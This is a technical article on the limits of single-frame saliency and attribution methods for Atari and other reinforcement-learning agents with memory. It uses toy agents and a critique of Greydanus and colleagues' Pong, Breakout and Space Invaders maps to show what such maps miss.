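# Single-frame attribution and agents that act over time

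## How game-playing agents decide, and what attribution measures

In the video game Pong, a player slides a paddle up and down one side of the screen to return a ball. A neural network that plays the game receives an image of the screen and chooses whether to move the paddle up, move it down or keep it still. Attribution is one way to explain the choice. It scores each part of the network's input by its effect on the output, and researchers often draw the scores as a heat map over the image, called a saliency map. If the network moves the paddle up, the map might mark the ball and the paddle. But Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, pointed out that a single Pong screen shows the ball's position and not its velocity, and the best place for the paddle depends on where the ball is heading. A network that reliably moves its paddle to the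 right place must therefore be using information besides the current image.

Many attribution methods were developed for image classifiers, whose entire input is one image. Agents act over time, but when these methods are applied to them, they usually score the current image and hold the agent's memory fixed. This is called single-frame attribution. It can miss what the agent remembers, how the current choice affects much later rewards, and any plan the network has formed internally.

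### Frames, rewards and policies

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) applied one network design, the deep Q-network (DQN), to seven Atari 2600 games in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and Atari games have been a standard test ever since. At each time step, the agent receives a frame, also called an observation, which is an image of the screen or, in a board game, the board. The agent then chooses an action, which on the Atari is one of at most 18 joystick and button combinations. After the action, it receives a reward, a number that in Atari games is the change in score.

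A policy is the rule, in these agents a network, that turns what the agent has seen into a probability for each action. Training aims at the whole stream of later rewards and usually counts distant ones for less. The discounted return from time $t$ is

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at time $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a worked case: with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that is 15 steps away counts as 0.86, and one that is 17 steps away as 0.84, so the agent has a slight reason to take the shorter route. With $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward counts.

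The agent's prediction of this return is its value estimate. Some networks output it alongside the policy. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) examined agents with one output for each action and one more for the value, so a single frame yields two saliency maps, one for the choice of action and one for the value estimate. DQN instead estimates a separate return for each action, called the Q-value, and takes the action with the highest Q-value.

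In a fully observed game, or Markov decision process (MDP), the current frame contains everything relevant to what happens next. A chess position comes close, apart from castling rights and repetitions. Blackjack is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) because one of the dealer's cards is face down. Pong is a POMDP if the agent gets one frame at a time, but approximately an MDP if it gets several. Hausknecht and Stone examined 49 Atari games and found none that remained partially observed once the agent had the last four frames. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, prefers to treat the whole Atari collection as partially observed and the extra frames as a way to cope with that, since changing their number strongly affects DQN's performance.

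In *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) built ten games, each in two versions with the same underlying rules. One version shows the full state and the other hides part of it. In the partially observed Breakout, for instance, the ball disappears. Any difference in an agent's behaviour between the two versions then comes from what the agent could see.

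### Three ways to use the past

The simplest way to supply the missing velocity is a frame stack, which feeds several recent frames into the network as one input. Mnih and colleagues shrank each screen to 84 by 84 grey pixels and stacked the last four, giving an input of 84 × 84 × 4 numbers. A filter in the network's early layers spans all four images and can respond to a ball that sits a little further left in each successive frame. By default, common Atari software repeats every action for four screens and stacks four of the resulting frames. At the console's 60 screens a second, the stack covers about a quarter of a second of play, and the network has no access to anything older.

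A recurrent agent receives one frame at a time and carries a hidden state, a fixed-size list of numbers, from each step to the next:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is the current frame, $h_{t-1}$ is the hidden state from the previous step, and $f$ is a learned function that is the same at every step. The policy computes action probabilities from $h_t$. In Pong, $h_{t-1}$ can hold the ball's last position, $o_t$ supplies the new one, and $f$ can store the difference between them in $h_t$. The equation doesn't limit how long information can last in the hidden state, though in practice the trained network may fail to preserve it.

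Hausknecht and Stone tested this design by replacing one layer of DQN with an LSTM (long short-term memory), a common recurrent layer whose learned gates control what it keeps and overwrites. They also made Pong harder by blanking each screen with probability one half, a version they called Flickering Pong. The recurrent network played well when given one frame at a time, and individual units in its LSTM layer responded to events that no single frame shows, such as the ball bouncing off a paddle or the agent missing it. But on nine ordinary Atari games, recurrence brought no systematic advantage over the four-frame stack. The recurrent network scored 2,875 on Frostbite, compared with 519 for the stack, and 3,269 on Beam Rider, compared with 6,923 for the stack.

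The third way is attention. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, keeps a window of past observations and computes a weight for each, so that the present step can draw directly on the earlier ones that matter. Esslinger, Platt and Amato (2022), in *Deep Transformer Q-Networks for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, fed the last $k$ observations to such a network and found that it learned partially observed tasks faster and more stably than a recurrent one. Wang and colleagues note that a frame stack or a fixed attention window is enough when reward depends on a constant number of recent steps, but fails when that number grows with the length of the episode.

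A frame stack or an attention window keeps old frames in the input, where an attribution method can score them like any other pixels. In a recurrent agent, an old frame affects the current action only through $h_{t-1}$, so a map that varies only $o_t$ cannot give that frame a score, however much the action depends on it.

### Gradients and perturbations

Attribution methods fall into two main families. Write $x$ for the input and $f(x)$ for the output to explain, say the network's score for "up". A gradient method gives pixel $i$ the score

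$$A_i = \left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

which is how fast the output changes as that one pixel becomes very slightly brighter or darker. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, drew saliency maps for image classifiers in this way, with a single backward pass through the network for the whole image.

A perturbation method removes the content of a region $R$ and runs the network again:

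$$A_R = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert f(x) - f(x_{-R})\rVert^2$$

where $x_{-R}$ is the input with that region altered and $f$ may now stand for the scores of all the actions together. The number measures how far the output moves when the network loses what the region showed. This form of the score is the one Greydanus and colleagues used, with a local blur as the alteration. It costs one run per region. They sampled every fifth pixel in each direction to keep the cost down, which leaves 256 runs for a frame of 80 by 80.

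The two scores can disagree even on simple functions. For $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$ at $x = 2$, the gradient is zero because a small change in $x$ leaves the output at 1, but setting $x$ to 0 lowers the output to 0. Removal can also miss inputs that matter. If $f(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2)$ and both inputs equal 1, removing either one alone changes nothing, so both get a score of zero even though the output depends entirely on the pair.

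Removing part of a frame also requires choosing what to put in its place. A grey square hides the ball but adds four edges and a patch of unusual colour, and the network may react to those. Greydanus and colleagues chose a blur because it mostly makes the ball's position uncertain. They objected to gradients for a similar reason, since the pixel changes a gradient describes need not correspond to any screen the game could produce. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude from a survey of the field that no attribution method is free of such assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A saliency map therefore has to be interpreted in light of the method that produced it, and a pixel ranking that only one method produces deserves little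 weight.

With a recurrent agent, the perturbation method compares the action scores for $(h_{t-1}, o_t)$ with those for $(h_{t-1}, o_t')$, where $o_t'$ is the blurred frame. The hidden state is the same in both, so the comparison measures how much the scores still depend on the blurred region of the new frame, given what the agent already has in memory. Greydanus and colleagues acknowledged this limitation, giving the example of an agent that works out a ball's velocity from earlier frames as well as the current one. Their map of a Pong agent preparing to return the ball highlighted little besides the agent's own paddle, but the ball's low score does not by itself show that the ball was irrelevant to the move.

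### Probes, interventions and activation patching

Other methods look inside the network or change its circumstances. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a chosen fact from a network's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute. To test whether a Pong agent tracks the ball's direction, researchers would record its hidden state over many games, label each record with the true direction, fit the probe on some of the records and test it on the rest. High accuracy would show that the direction can be decoded from the hidden state, but not that the agent uses it. For example, if a hidden state consisted of the ball's velocity and the current score, and the policy read only the velocity, a probe could recover the score perfectly even though changing that number would never alter a move. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reports the related worry that a complex probe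 may infer features the network never uses, which is one reason to prefer linear probes. A failed probe is also poor evidence that the information is absent, according to *Representation in large language models* (2025), because the network may store it in a form the probe cannot read.

An intervention is a deliberate change to the game, the input or the activations, made to see what happens. Blurring a patch of the frame is a small intervention on the input, and it shows something about how the network responds to that altered image. Testing whether the ball matters to the agent during play requires a broader intervention, such as moving the ball inside the game, which produces a natural screen, changes what the opponent does and affects every later frame. Sarpong and Commey warn against confusing attribution scores with causal effects, which most attribution methods capture only under assumptions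 that researchers rarely state. A well-designed intervention can establish that a factor affects behaviour, but not which part of the network carries the effect.

Activation patching tests whether a network's output depends on particular internal activations. Researchers run the network on two inputs that differ in one respect, copy some activations from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes to match the run they came from. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that this applies the logic of perturbation to a network's components instead of its pixels. In Pong, for example, two rallies could end on an identical frame, one with the ball rising and the other with it falling. If copying the hidden state from the first rally into the second changes the move from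 "down" to "up", the hidden state carries the information the move depends on. Copying a few units at a time would help locate that information. The conclusion is limited to the pairs of runs tested, and mixing activations from very different situations may put the network into a state it would never reach in play.

### Memory, credit and planning

*When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) separately defines memory and credit assignment, which are easy to confuse because both link events far apart in time. The memory length of a policy is the smallest number of recent observations and actions needed to determine its action probabilities. Temporal credit assignment means finding out which earlier actions or events produced a later reward, and its length is the number of future steps that must pass before the best action has earned more than any alternative. A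 task can require long memory without long-term credit assignment, or the reverse. In a game called Delayed Catch, the agent needs only the current observation to act well, but the reward for all its catches arrives at the end, so the credit length is the whole episode. The Passive T-Maze, a simple maze task from the same paper, has a memory length equal to the whole episode and a credit length of 1. Transformers helped with memory, up to 1,500 steps back, but did not improve long-term credit assignment.

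Claims about memory and claims about credit need different evidence. For memory, a probe can show that an earlier event is still decodable from the hidden state, and patching can show that the action depends on that information. Claims about credit concern the game as well as the network. A saliency map for the value estimate shows which pixels raise the predicted return, but those pixels may be signs of a coming reward that an action hundreds of steps earlier secured. Testing whether that action mattered requires comparing outcomes with and without it, either by replaying the game or by using a model to predict them.

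Planning poses a separate difficulty, even when the frame hides nothing. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares, the board contains all the information a solver needs, so attribution to its squares can in principle cover the entire input. But in choosing its first move, the network may represent a sequence of future actions (a plan), use information about future moves to pick the present one (look-ahead), or generate several candidate plans, evaluate them and choose among them (search). A heat map over the squares looks much the same in all these cases, and also for a network that has only learned which move tends to suit which pattern. A probe that predicts the agent's fifth move from its present activations gives more evidence of a plan, but the layout of the board may make that move predictable without one. Stronger evidence comes from changing the activations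 that seem to encode the plan and checking whether the agent then carries out the altered plan over the following steps.

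## Five toy agents that a map of the current frame misdescribes

An attribution map is hard to judge when nobody knows how the network reached its decision. One solution is to build a network whose workings the researcher knows in advance. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, set the weights of four small LSTMs by hand so that they solved simple tasks on strings of symbols without error, then applied five attribution methods to them. Each method missed symbols that mattered, or marked symbols that didn't, on at least some of the networks. Agents simple enough to work through on paper can test single-frame maps in the same way.

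### The chain rule for an earlier frame

Let $y_t = g(h_t)$ be the action scores that a recurrent agent computes from its hidden state $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t)$. A gradient map of the current frame holds $h_{t-1}$ fixed and computes

$$\left.\frac{\partial y_t}{\partial o_t}\right|_{h_{t-1}} = \frac{\partial y_t}{\partial h_t}\,\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial o_t}$$

An earlier frame $o_{t-k}$ affects $y_t$ only through the $k$ updates of the hidden state that came after it, so the chain rule adds one factor for each of them:

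$$\frac{\partial y_t}{\partial o_{t-k}} = \frac{\partial y_t}{\partial h_t}\left(\prod_{i=t-k+1}^{t}\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial h_{i-1}}\right)\frac{\partial h_{t-k}}{\partial o_{t-k}}$$

If every frame changes slightly, the total change in the scores is approximately

$$\delta y_t \approx \sum_{k=0}^{t-1}\frac{\partial y_t}{\partial o_{t-k}}\,\delta o_{t-k}$$

A single-frame map keeps the term with $k=0$ and drops the rest. The perturbation score of Greydanus and colleagues has the same limit.

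How much a map of the current frame leaves out depends on the product of the memory's step-to-step derivatives. *Quantifying Memory Use in Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Range* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rus and Rusch, 2025) works out the case of a linear memory, $h_t = Ah_{t-1} + Co_t$ with readout $y_t = Qh_t$, where the derivative for a frame $k$ steps back is $QA^kC$. If $A$ is a single number, 0.5, a frame ten steps back has about a thousandth of its original influence. If $A$ is 0.99, it still has about 90 percent. According to *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2019), the factors in an LSTM depend mainly on the forget gate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the old memory survives each step. If the gate stays at 0.9, about 1.5 percent of the old memory remains after forty steps.

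Even the full sum treats the recorded frames as given. In play, the frame at $t-k$ also influenced the action at $t-k$, which helped to determine the frames that followed. *Neural Network Attributions* (2019) points out more generally that when a recurrent network's outputs feed back into its inputs, changing an early input changes the distribution of later ones. The chain-rule product includes an old frame's effect through the agent's memory but not its effect through the game. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues likewise differentiate the policy but not the simulator.

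Perturbation methods involve a similar choice about what to hold fixed. In *TimeSHAP*, Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2020) describe three options. A method can freeze the hidden state and perturb only the newest input. It can perturb the hidden state as one block, which gives a single score for the whole past. Or it can perturb inputs throughout the sequence, which gives each past event its own score. They applied the third option to a network that detects bank account takeovers. In the cases the network flagged, the newest event accounted for 41 percent of the score on average, so freezing the hidden state would have left more than half of it unexplained.

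### Completeness and a baseline for memory

One attribution method comes with a guarantee that seems to rule out such gaps. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, starts from a baseline input $x'$, such as a black image, and adds up the gradient along the straight line from there to the real input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

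The scores always sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. But if the hidden state stays fixed, the sum for a recurrent agent is

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = y_t(h_{t-1}, o_t) - y_t(h_{t-1}, o')$$

where $o'$ is the baseline frame. Suppose the score for "up" is 5 on the real frame and 4 on a black frame with the same memory. The pixel scores add up to 1, exactly as completeness requires, and the other 4 points go to nothing on the map.

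To give memory its share of the credit, the method also needs a baseline for the hidden state. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that gives a score near zero and contains no signal. A black image does this fairly well for an object classifier, but a hidden state has no obvious equivalent. Researchers could use a vector of zeros, the state at the start of an episode or the average state during play, and the credit can differ depending on which they choose.

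Suppose an agent stores a remembered cue as 0 for "left" and 1 for "right", and its score for turning right equals the stored number. With a baseline of zero, a remembered "right" gets an attribution of 1 and a remembered "left" gets 0, as if the agent had remembered nothing. With the average state, 0.5, as the baseline, the attributions are 0.5 and −0.5. A zero baseline would also give 0.5 and −0.5 if the network stored "right" as +1 and "left" as −1, with its readout adjusted so that the agent behaved the same.

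Zero can also have a definite meaning inside the network. In one of Hao's hand-built LSTMs, replacing a single symbol with zeros set the hidden state to zero, which was that network's code for "nothing read yet", so removing one symbol also erased everything before it. Greydanus and colleagues also used zero as the reference in a preliminary test of memory, in which they shrank their agents' LSTM cell state, its longer-lasting store, by 1 percent. In an agent that stores the ball's height directly, that cut moves the remembered ball by 0.4 pixels at height 40 and by 0.1 at height 10, although the agent may need its memory equally in both cases. Sarpong and Commey include the reference point among five choices that a study should report with its maps, and a study of a recurrent agent should also report the reference it uses for memory.

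### Three agents that rely on earlier frames

The recall agent sees a cue at the start of a corridor, +1 for left or −1 for right. Ten steps later it reaches a junction and turns the way the cue indicated. Its hidden state is a queue of past cue values, and its output is $y_t = o_{t-10}$. The derivative of the output is 1 with respect to the frame ten steps back and 0 with respect to every other frame, including the current one. Blurring the junction doesn't change the output either. If the agent runs the corridor once with each cue, it sees the same junction and turns in opposite directions, but the map is blank both times.

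The blank map is accurate, because the junction's appearance has no effect once the cue is in memory. It would mislead only someone who took it to mean that the turn was random or built in. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues summarise an agent's use of the past by the average lag of its inputs, weighting each input by the size of the derivative with respect to it. This average equals the delay, here 10, for an exact copying rule, but it was often longer than the delay in trained agents.

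The velocity agent detects which way a ball is moving. Its output is $y_t = x_t - x_{t-1}$, where $x$ is the ball's height, and the agent moves up if the output is positive. If the ball is at 37 and then at 40, the output is 3. Raising the ball by 5 pixels in both frames still gives 45 − 42 = 3, so position has no effect on this agent. But a single-frame method raises the ball only in the current frame. The output rises from 3 to 8, the score (half the squared change in output) is $\tfrac12 \times 5^2 = 12.5$, and the map marks the ball's position as important. The output's derivatives are +1 for the current frame and −1 for the previous one. They cancel when both frames shift together, but the map includes only the current frame's derivative.

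Changing one frame also creates a history that the game could not have produced. The ball climbs 3 pixels a frame to 37, then jumps to 45 or, if the method uses a blur, becomes a smudge. The agent never saw such a sequence in training. For this reason, *ReShap* (2026) warns that masking the inputs of a trained policy can give unreliable attributions.

For the same agent and frame, the ball's score can depend on what the method puts in the ball's place. Sarpong and Commey distinguish between drawing a replacement from a fixed reference distribution and drawing one that is likely given everything else the network has received. The two agree only when the inputs are independent, and successive frames of a game are far from independent. If earlier frames showed the ball at 34 and 37, the likely replacement in a predictable game is 40, so the output stays at 3 and the ball gets a score of zero.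 A replacement from elsewhere in the game, say at height 20, gives an output of −17 and reverses the move.

The smoothing agent follows a ball through noisy frames by averaging. Its estimate of the ball's height is

$$e_t = 0.9\,e_{t-1} + 0.1\,x_t$$

and it moves its paddle to that height. The frame $k$ steps back has a weight of $0.1 \times 0.9^k$, and over a long history the weights add up to 1. Moving the ball by one pixel in the current frame shifts the paddle by 0.1. Moving it by one pixel in every frame shifts the paddle by 1.0. Under a squared score these become 0.005 and 0.5, a hundredfold difference, so the ball can look almost irrelevant on the map of an agent that does nothing except follow it. The ball's low score on the Pong map of Greydanus and colleagues is compatible with an agent of this kind.

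The average lag is $0.9/0.1 = 9$ steps, and frames at least ten steps old carry 35 percent of the weight. Adding up separate squared maps for every past frame gives a total of about 0.026, still only a nineteenth of the effect of moving the ball in all the frames together. When many frames carry the same information, a method has to change them together to measure how much the agent relies on that information.

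### The same frame, a different action

Another agent stands at the left end of a corridor, on square 0, with an exit on square 4. The frame stays the same until the agent moves. Each time the agent sees the frame, it marks the exit in its hidden state, plus any open square next to one it marked on an earlier viewing. The marks reach square 4 on the first viewing, square 3 on the second, square 2 on the third and square 1 on the fourth. The agent steps right once the square beside it has a mark, so it waits on the first three viewings and moves on the fourth, although the frame has not changed. Thinking steps are steps on which an agent sees the same frame again and computes without acting. Trained Sokoban networks also use them.

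The single-frame maps are misleading even though the frame contains everything the agent needs. On the first three viewings, the agent still waits when any one thing is removed from the current frame, so the maps are blank. On the fourth, blocking square 1 stops the move, but removing the exit does not, because the hidden state already contains the marks on squares 4, 3 and 2. None of the four maps shows the exit, even though it is the reason the agent moves at all.

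A second agent could work in the opposite direction, marking squares outward from itself and stepping right once the marks reach the exit. It would also wait three times and move on the fourth viewing, and the two agents would make their first move at the same time in a corridor of any length. But this agent's fourth map highlights the exit and leaves square 1 blank. The maps differ because altering one of four identical frames produces a sequence the game never shows, and the two agents respond differently to such sequences.

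Hao found a similar split in working networks. Two of the hand-built LSTMs detected certain pairs of letters in a string, one by keeping counts and the other by moving between a fixed set of states. They gave the same answer for every string, but their attribution maps were very different. Three of the five attribution methods marked only the last letter in explaining the state-based network's answer.

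### A move that depends on two later conditions

The last agent has no memory and sees a whole game board. It is considering a sacrifice that works only if an enemy guard cannot recapture and the back row is open one move later. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ each equal 1 if the corresponding condition holds and 0 otherwise, and let the agent's score for the sacrifice be $\min(x_1, x_2)$. The score is 1 when both conditions hold, and removing either one lowers it to 0. The map marks the guard and the back row equally.

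An agent whose score was $x_1 + x_2$ would get the same map, since removing either condition lowers its score from 2 to 1. But each condition has some value alone for that agent, while in the original agent neither has any value without the other. The map also doesn't show that the guard matters first and the back row second. Swapping $x_1$ and $x_2$ leaves the formula unchanged, so a method that treats equivalent inputs equally must give both the same score, whichever matters first.

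More elaborate scoring rules don't remove the ambiguity. Shapley values, a method from game theory, average the effect of adding an input over every order in which the inputs could be added. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates them with a parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties can form a majority, so each party gets a Shapley value of one third. Each would also get one third if passing a vote required all three parties. Equal scores therefore fit both a rule that needs any two conditions and a rule that needs all three.

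Two methods can also divide credit differently for the same rule. Sundararajan and colleagues consider $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$ and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller input all along the path from the baseline and so sets the output. The Shapley calculation gives each input one half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two "somewhat subjective" and acknowledge that their method does not address interactions between inputs or the logic a network uses.

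### What a longer window repairs

The recall, velocity and smoothing agents all depend on frames that the map leaves out. Scoring a longer window of input can fix this if the window reaches back far enough. The length required may differ between the agent's outputs. Ni and colleagues prove that the best policy with the shortest possible memory never needs a longer history than its value function does, so a window long enough to explain an action may be too short to explain the value estimate.

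The method also has to measure the added frames properly. Ismail and colleagues trained an LSTM to classify sequences of 100 steps that were random noise except for a block of raised or lowered values in the middle. The LSTM was right 98.6 percent of the time, so it must have used the block. But the overlap between its gradient map and the block was 0.000, even though the map covered every step. Hao found a similar failure in an LSTM that kept a stack of open brackets and predicted the next closing one. Its internal units were saturated, so small changes in their inputs had almost no effect on their outputs, and all three gradient-based methods gave every bracket a score of zero.

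Integrated gradients over a longer window also depends on the baseline. For the velocity agent with the ball at 37 and then 40, a baseline of zero in both frames gives scores of −37 and +40. They sum to the correct output of 3, but their sizes mainly reflect the ball's position, which the agent ignores. If the baseline is a ball resting at 37 in both frames, the scores are 0 and 3. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, object that a zero baseline shrinks all time steps together, so the method never tests the effect of disrupting the relation between them. The shrunken sequences may also be unlike anything in training. Their alternative keeps randomly chosen stretches at their true values and scales down the rest.

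Including more past frames in the window doesn't connect a decision to its outcome. In Delayed Catch, the policy needs no older frames, and the reward that would show whether it acted well comes after the decision, so a window over past frames can't include it. Similarly, if the board-game agent overlooks a defence its opponent has, the sacrifice fails, but the map looks exactly as it would have if the sacrifice had succeeded.

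Beechey and colleagues therefore separate an agent's behaviour (the subject of a policy map) from its predictions (the subject of a value map) and from the outcomes it obtains. They show that earlier uses of Shapley values in reinforcement learning did not explain outcomes. According to their conference paper, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), this is because an agent that could not observe some feature would probably act differently, which would change its rewards.

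Mapping more of the input also does not reveal the computation between input and action. For the corridor agent, a map covering all four viewings does show the exit again, because removing the exit from the first frame delays the move. It still does not show the marks spreading through the hidden state, since they are not part of any frame. For the board-game agent, there is no more input to map, because the agent has no memory and the map already covers the whole board.

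This limit follows from a property that Sundararajan and colleagues require of any attribution method. If two networks give equal outputs for all inputs, they must get equal attributions, even if they work differently inside. The requirement is reasonable when the aim is to divide an output among the inputs, but it also means that a network that searches through future moves and a giant lookup table with the same outputs would get identical maps over any number of frames. Different maps are also weak evidence of different computations, since Hao obtained visibly different maps from almost identical networks that classified every string the same way.

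## Saliency maps of Atari agents with memory

Early saliency maps of Atari agents explained networks without recurrent memory. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, split the last layers of a DQN into two streams. One estimates the value of the current situation, and the other estimates each action's advantage, or how much better it is than the agent's average choice. They drew a gradient map for each stream on the racing game Enduro. The value map highlighted the road, especially the horizon where new cars appear, and the score. The advantage map was nearly blank on an open road but highlighted a car directly ahead. Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, arranged 120,000 game states on a plane according to the network's internal activations and let a user click on any point to see its frame and gradient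 map.

Both groups studied networks that take a frame stack as input, so the gradient covered every frame the network could use. In 2018, Greydanus and colleagues applied saliency maps to recurrent agents, whose input no longer includes older frames. Their paper is the main historical example of single-frame attribution for agents with memory.

### The blur and the stored hidden state

Greydanus and colleagues trained each agent for 40 million frames with A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), a method in which many copies of an agent play at once and update one shared network. At each step, the agent received one grey frame of 80 by 80 pixels. Four convolutional layers reduced the frame to 800 numbers, an LSTM layer with 256 units combined these with information kept from earlier steps, and a final layer produced a score for each action and a value estimate. Since a single frame doesn't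 show a ball's velocity, the agent could track it only through the LSTM.

To measure the importance of the area around pixel $(i,j)$, they blended the frame with a blurred copy of itself:

$$\Phi(I_t,i,j) = I_t \odot (1-M_{ij}) + A(I_t)\odot M_{ij}$$

Here $I_t$ is the current frame, $A(I_t)$ is the blurred copy, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The mask $M_{ij}$ is bell-shaped, with a standard deviation of five pixels. If the mask equals 1 at its centre, the central pixel comes entirely from the blurred copy. The blurred copy contributes 61 percent five pixels from the centre and 14 percent ten pixels from it.

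The saliency score compares the network's output with and without the blur:

$$S_\pi(t,i,j)=\tfrac12\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t-1},\,I_t)-\pi_u(I_{1:t-1},\,\Phi(I_t,i,j))\rVert^2$$

Here $I_{1:t-1}$ stands for all the earlier frames. The vector $\pi_u$ contains the logits, the action scores before the network converts them into probabilities. Replacing $\pi_u$ with the value estimate gives the second map. Greydanus and colleagues drew the policy map in blue and the value map in red.

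They chose logits because the maps looked sharper than maps based on probabilities. But the size of a change in logits need not match the size of the change in the agent's behaviour. If a blur raised the logits of all six Pong actions by 1, the score would be 3, but every probability would stay the same. If a blur changed the two highest logits from 2.0 and 1.9 to 1.9 and 2.0, the agent's preferred action would change, but the score would be only 0.01. The score also has no sign, so a bright patch may have pushed the agent towards its chosen action or away from it.

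Both terms of the formula contain the same earlier frames, so the blur affects only the newest frame. In Greydanus and colleagues' Breakout notebook, the code loads the LSTM state recorded at an earlier step and leaves it unchanged. xaitk-saliency's tutorial *Saliency Generation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* applies the method to the same agent and also runs every blurred version of a frame with one stored state. Its code saves each frame after the agent has moved, so it pairs the frame with a state one step older than the one the agent used in play. The comparison is still consistent because the blurred and unblurred runs share this older state, but both runs are missing one frame of the agent's history.

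The method also leaves out how the current frame affects later decisions. Blurring a frame changes what the LSTM stores, but the next frame's map is computed from the recorded state, which the blur did not affect. The recall agent described earlier, which sees a cue and turns ten steps later, would get a blank map both when it sees the cue and when it turns. A video of its maps would be blank throughout, so viewing the map for every frame would not show that the turn depended on the cue.

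### Space Invaders and Breakout

Greydanus and colleagues made videos of their saliency maps and looked for the agents' strategies. In Space Invaders, the player shoots at rows of descending aliens. The researchers could not tell from the agent's play alone whether it was aiming at individual aliens or firing into dense groups. In the videos, the policy map marked one alien, the agent shot at that alien, and the value map marked it shortly before the reward arrived. They concluded that the agent had learned to aim.

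The order of these events is evidence for aiming, since an agent firing at random would have no tendency to shoot the alien its policy map had just marked. But aiming means selecting a target and keeping it over several frames, and each map measures the effect of only one frame. A stronger test would remove the marked alien and check whether the agent redirected its shot.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Strong agents often dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces along the top and clears many bricks. Greydanus and colleagues expected the maps to mark possible tunnel sites from early in the game. Instead, the value map showed little activity in one frame, and 20 frames later it marked the far left of the wall and continued to do so for another 70 frames. They described this as a "tunneling mode" that the agent enters and leaves within a single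 frame.

Because these marks appear on the value map, they show that the predicted return depended on that part of the wall. A partly dug tunnel is a sign of coming reward whether or not the agent is aiming at it. The marks could also persist over many frames without the agent holding a mode in memory, because the wall stays on the screen. xaitk-saliency also showed that holes in the wall had a large effect on the agent's value estimate, which supports the map but doesn't show whether the agent was aiming at the tunnel. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) moved the tunnel in games played by non-recurrent agents, and the marks did not reliably follow it.

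Greydanus and colleagues also compared networks saved every ten million frames during training. In Breakout, the marks were scattered at first, but later the policy map concentrated on the ball and paddle and the value map concentrated on the tunnel. In Space Invaders, the maps centred on the shield in front of the ship when agents were half-trained and on individual aliens once they were fully trained. The frames came from games played by the fully trained agents, so the earlier networks may have been responding to situations they would not have reached themselves.

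### The missing ball in Pong

The Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95 percent of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not return. Before they saw the maps, Greydanus and colleagues thought the agent lured its opponent towards the bottom of the screen and then aimed at the top. But as the ball approached, the map marked the agent's own paddle and hardly marked the ball or anything else. After the kill shot, the marks centred on the ball.

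Greydanus and colleagues explained the first map by saying that Pong is deterministic. If the ball and opponent move in fixed ways, the agent has little need to check them in each frame. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of actions that almost always wins a point, and had overfitted to this opponent. In the 2017 workshop version, they wrote that the agent attended to little besides its paddle "probably because" the movements were deterministic. They dropped "probably" in 2018. Atrey and colleagues list the Pong interpretations among claims made without an accompanying experiment.

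They explained the second map by pointing out that neither paddle can affect the outcome after a kill shot. This makes sense for the value estimate, because the ball's position still shows that a point is coming. It is less convincing for the policy, because if no action can change the outcome, the ball gives the agent no reason to prefer one action over another.

The agent's memory is another possible explanation for the ball's absence from the saliency map. This is an inference from the network's design, and the paper's experiments do not establish it. By the time the ball approaches the paddle, the LSTM has received its position in many earlier frames. If the hidden state contains the ball's path, one more view of the ball adds little, so blurring it has little effect. The smoothing agent described earlier shows how a ball can have a low score in any single frame even when the agent follows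 it constantly.

Hausknecht and Stone provide some evidence that a recurrent Atari agent can work this way. They trained recurrent and frame-stack agents on nine ordinary games, then blanked some of the screens at random during testing. Both kinds of agent lost much of their score, but the recurrent agents kept more of it. Their memory could partly make up for missing frames, although they had not trained with any missing. Their networks differed from those of the A3C agents, so the result shows only that the explanation is plausible.

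The two explanations overlap, because a ball that moves predictably is easy to follow from memory. If the hidden state contains the ball's path, that path determines where the paddle goes throughout, whereas if the agent is executing a fixed series of actions, the path no longer matters once the series has begun.

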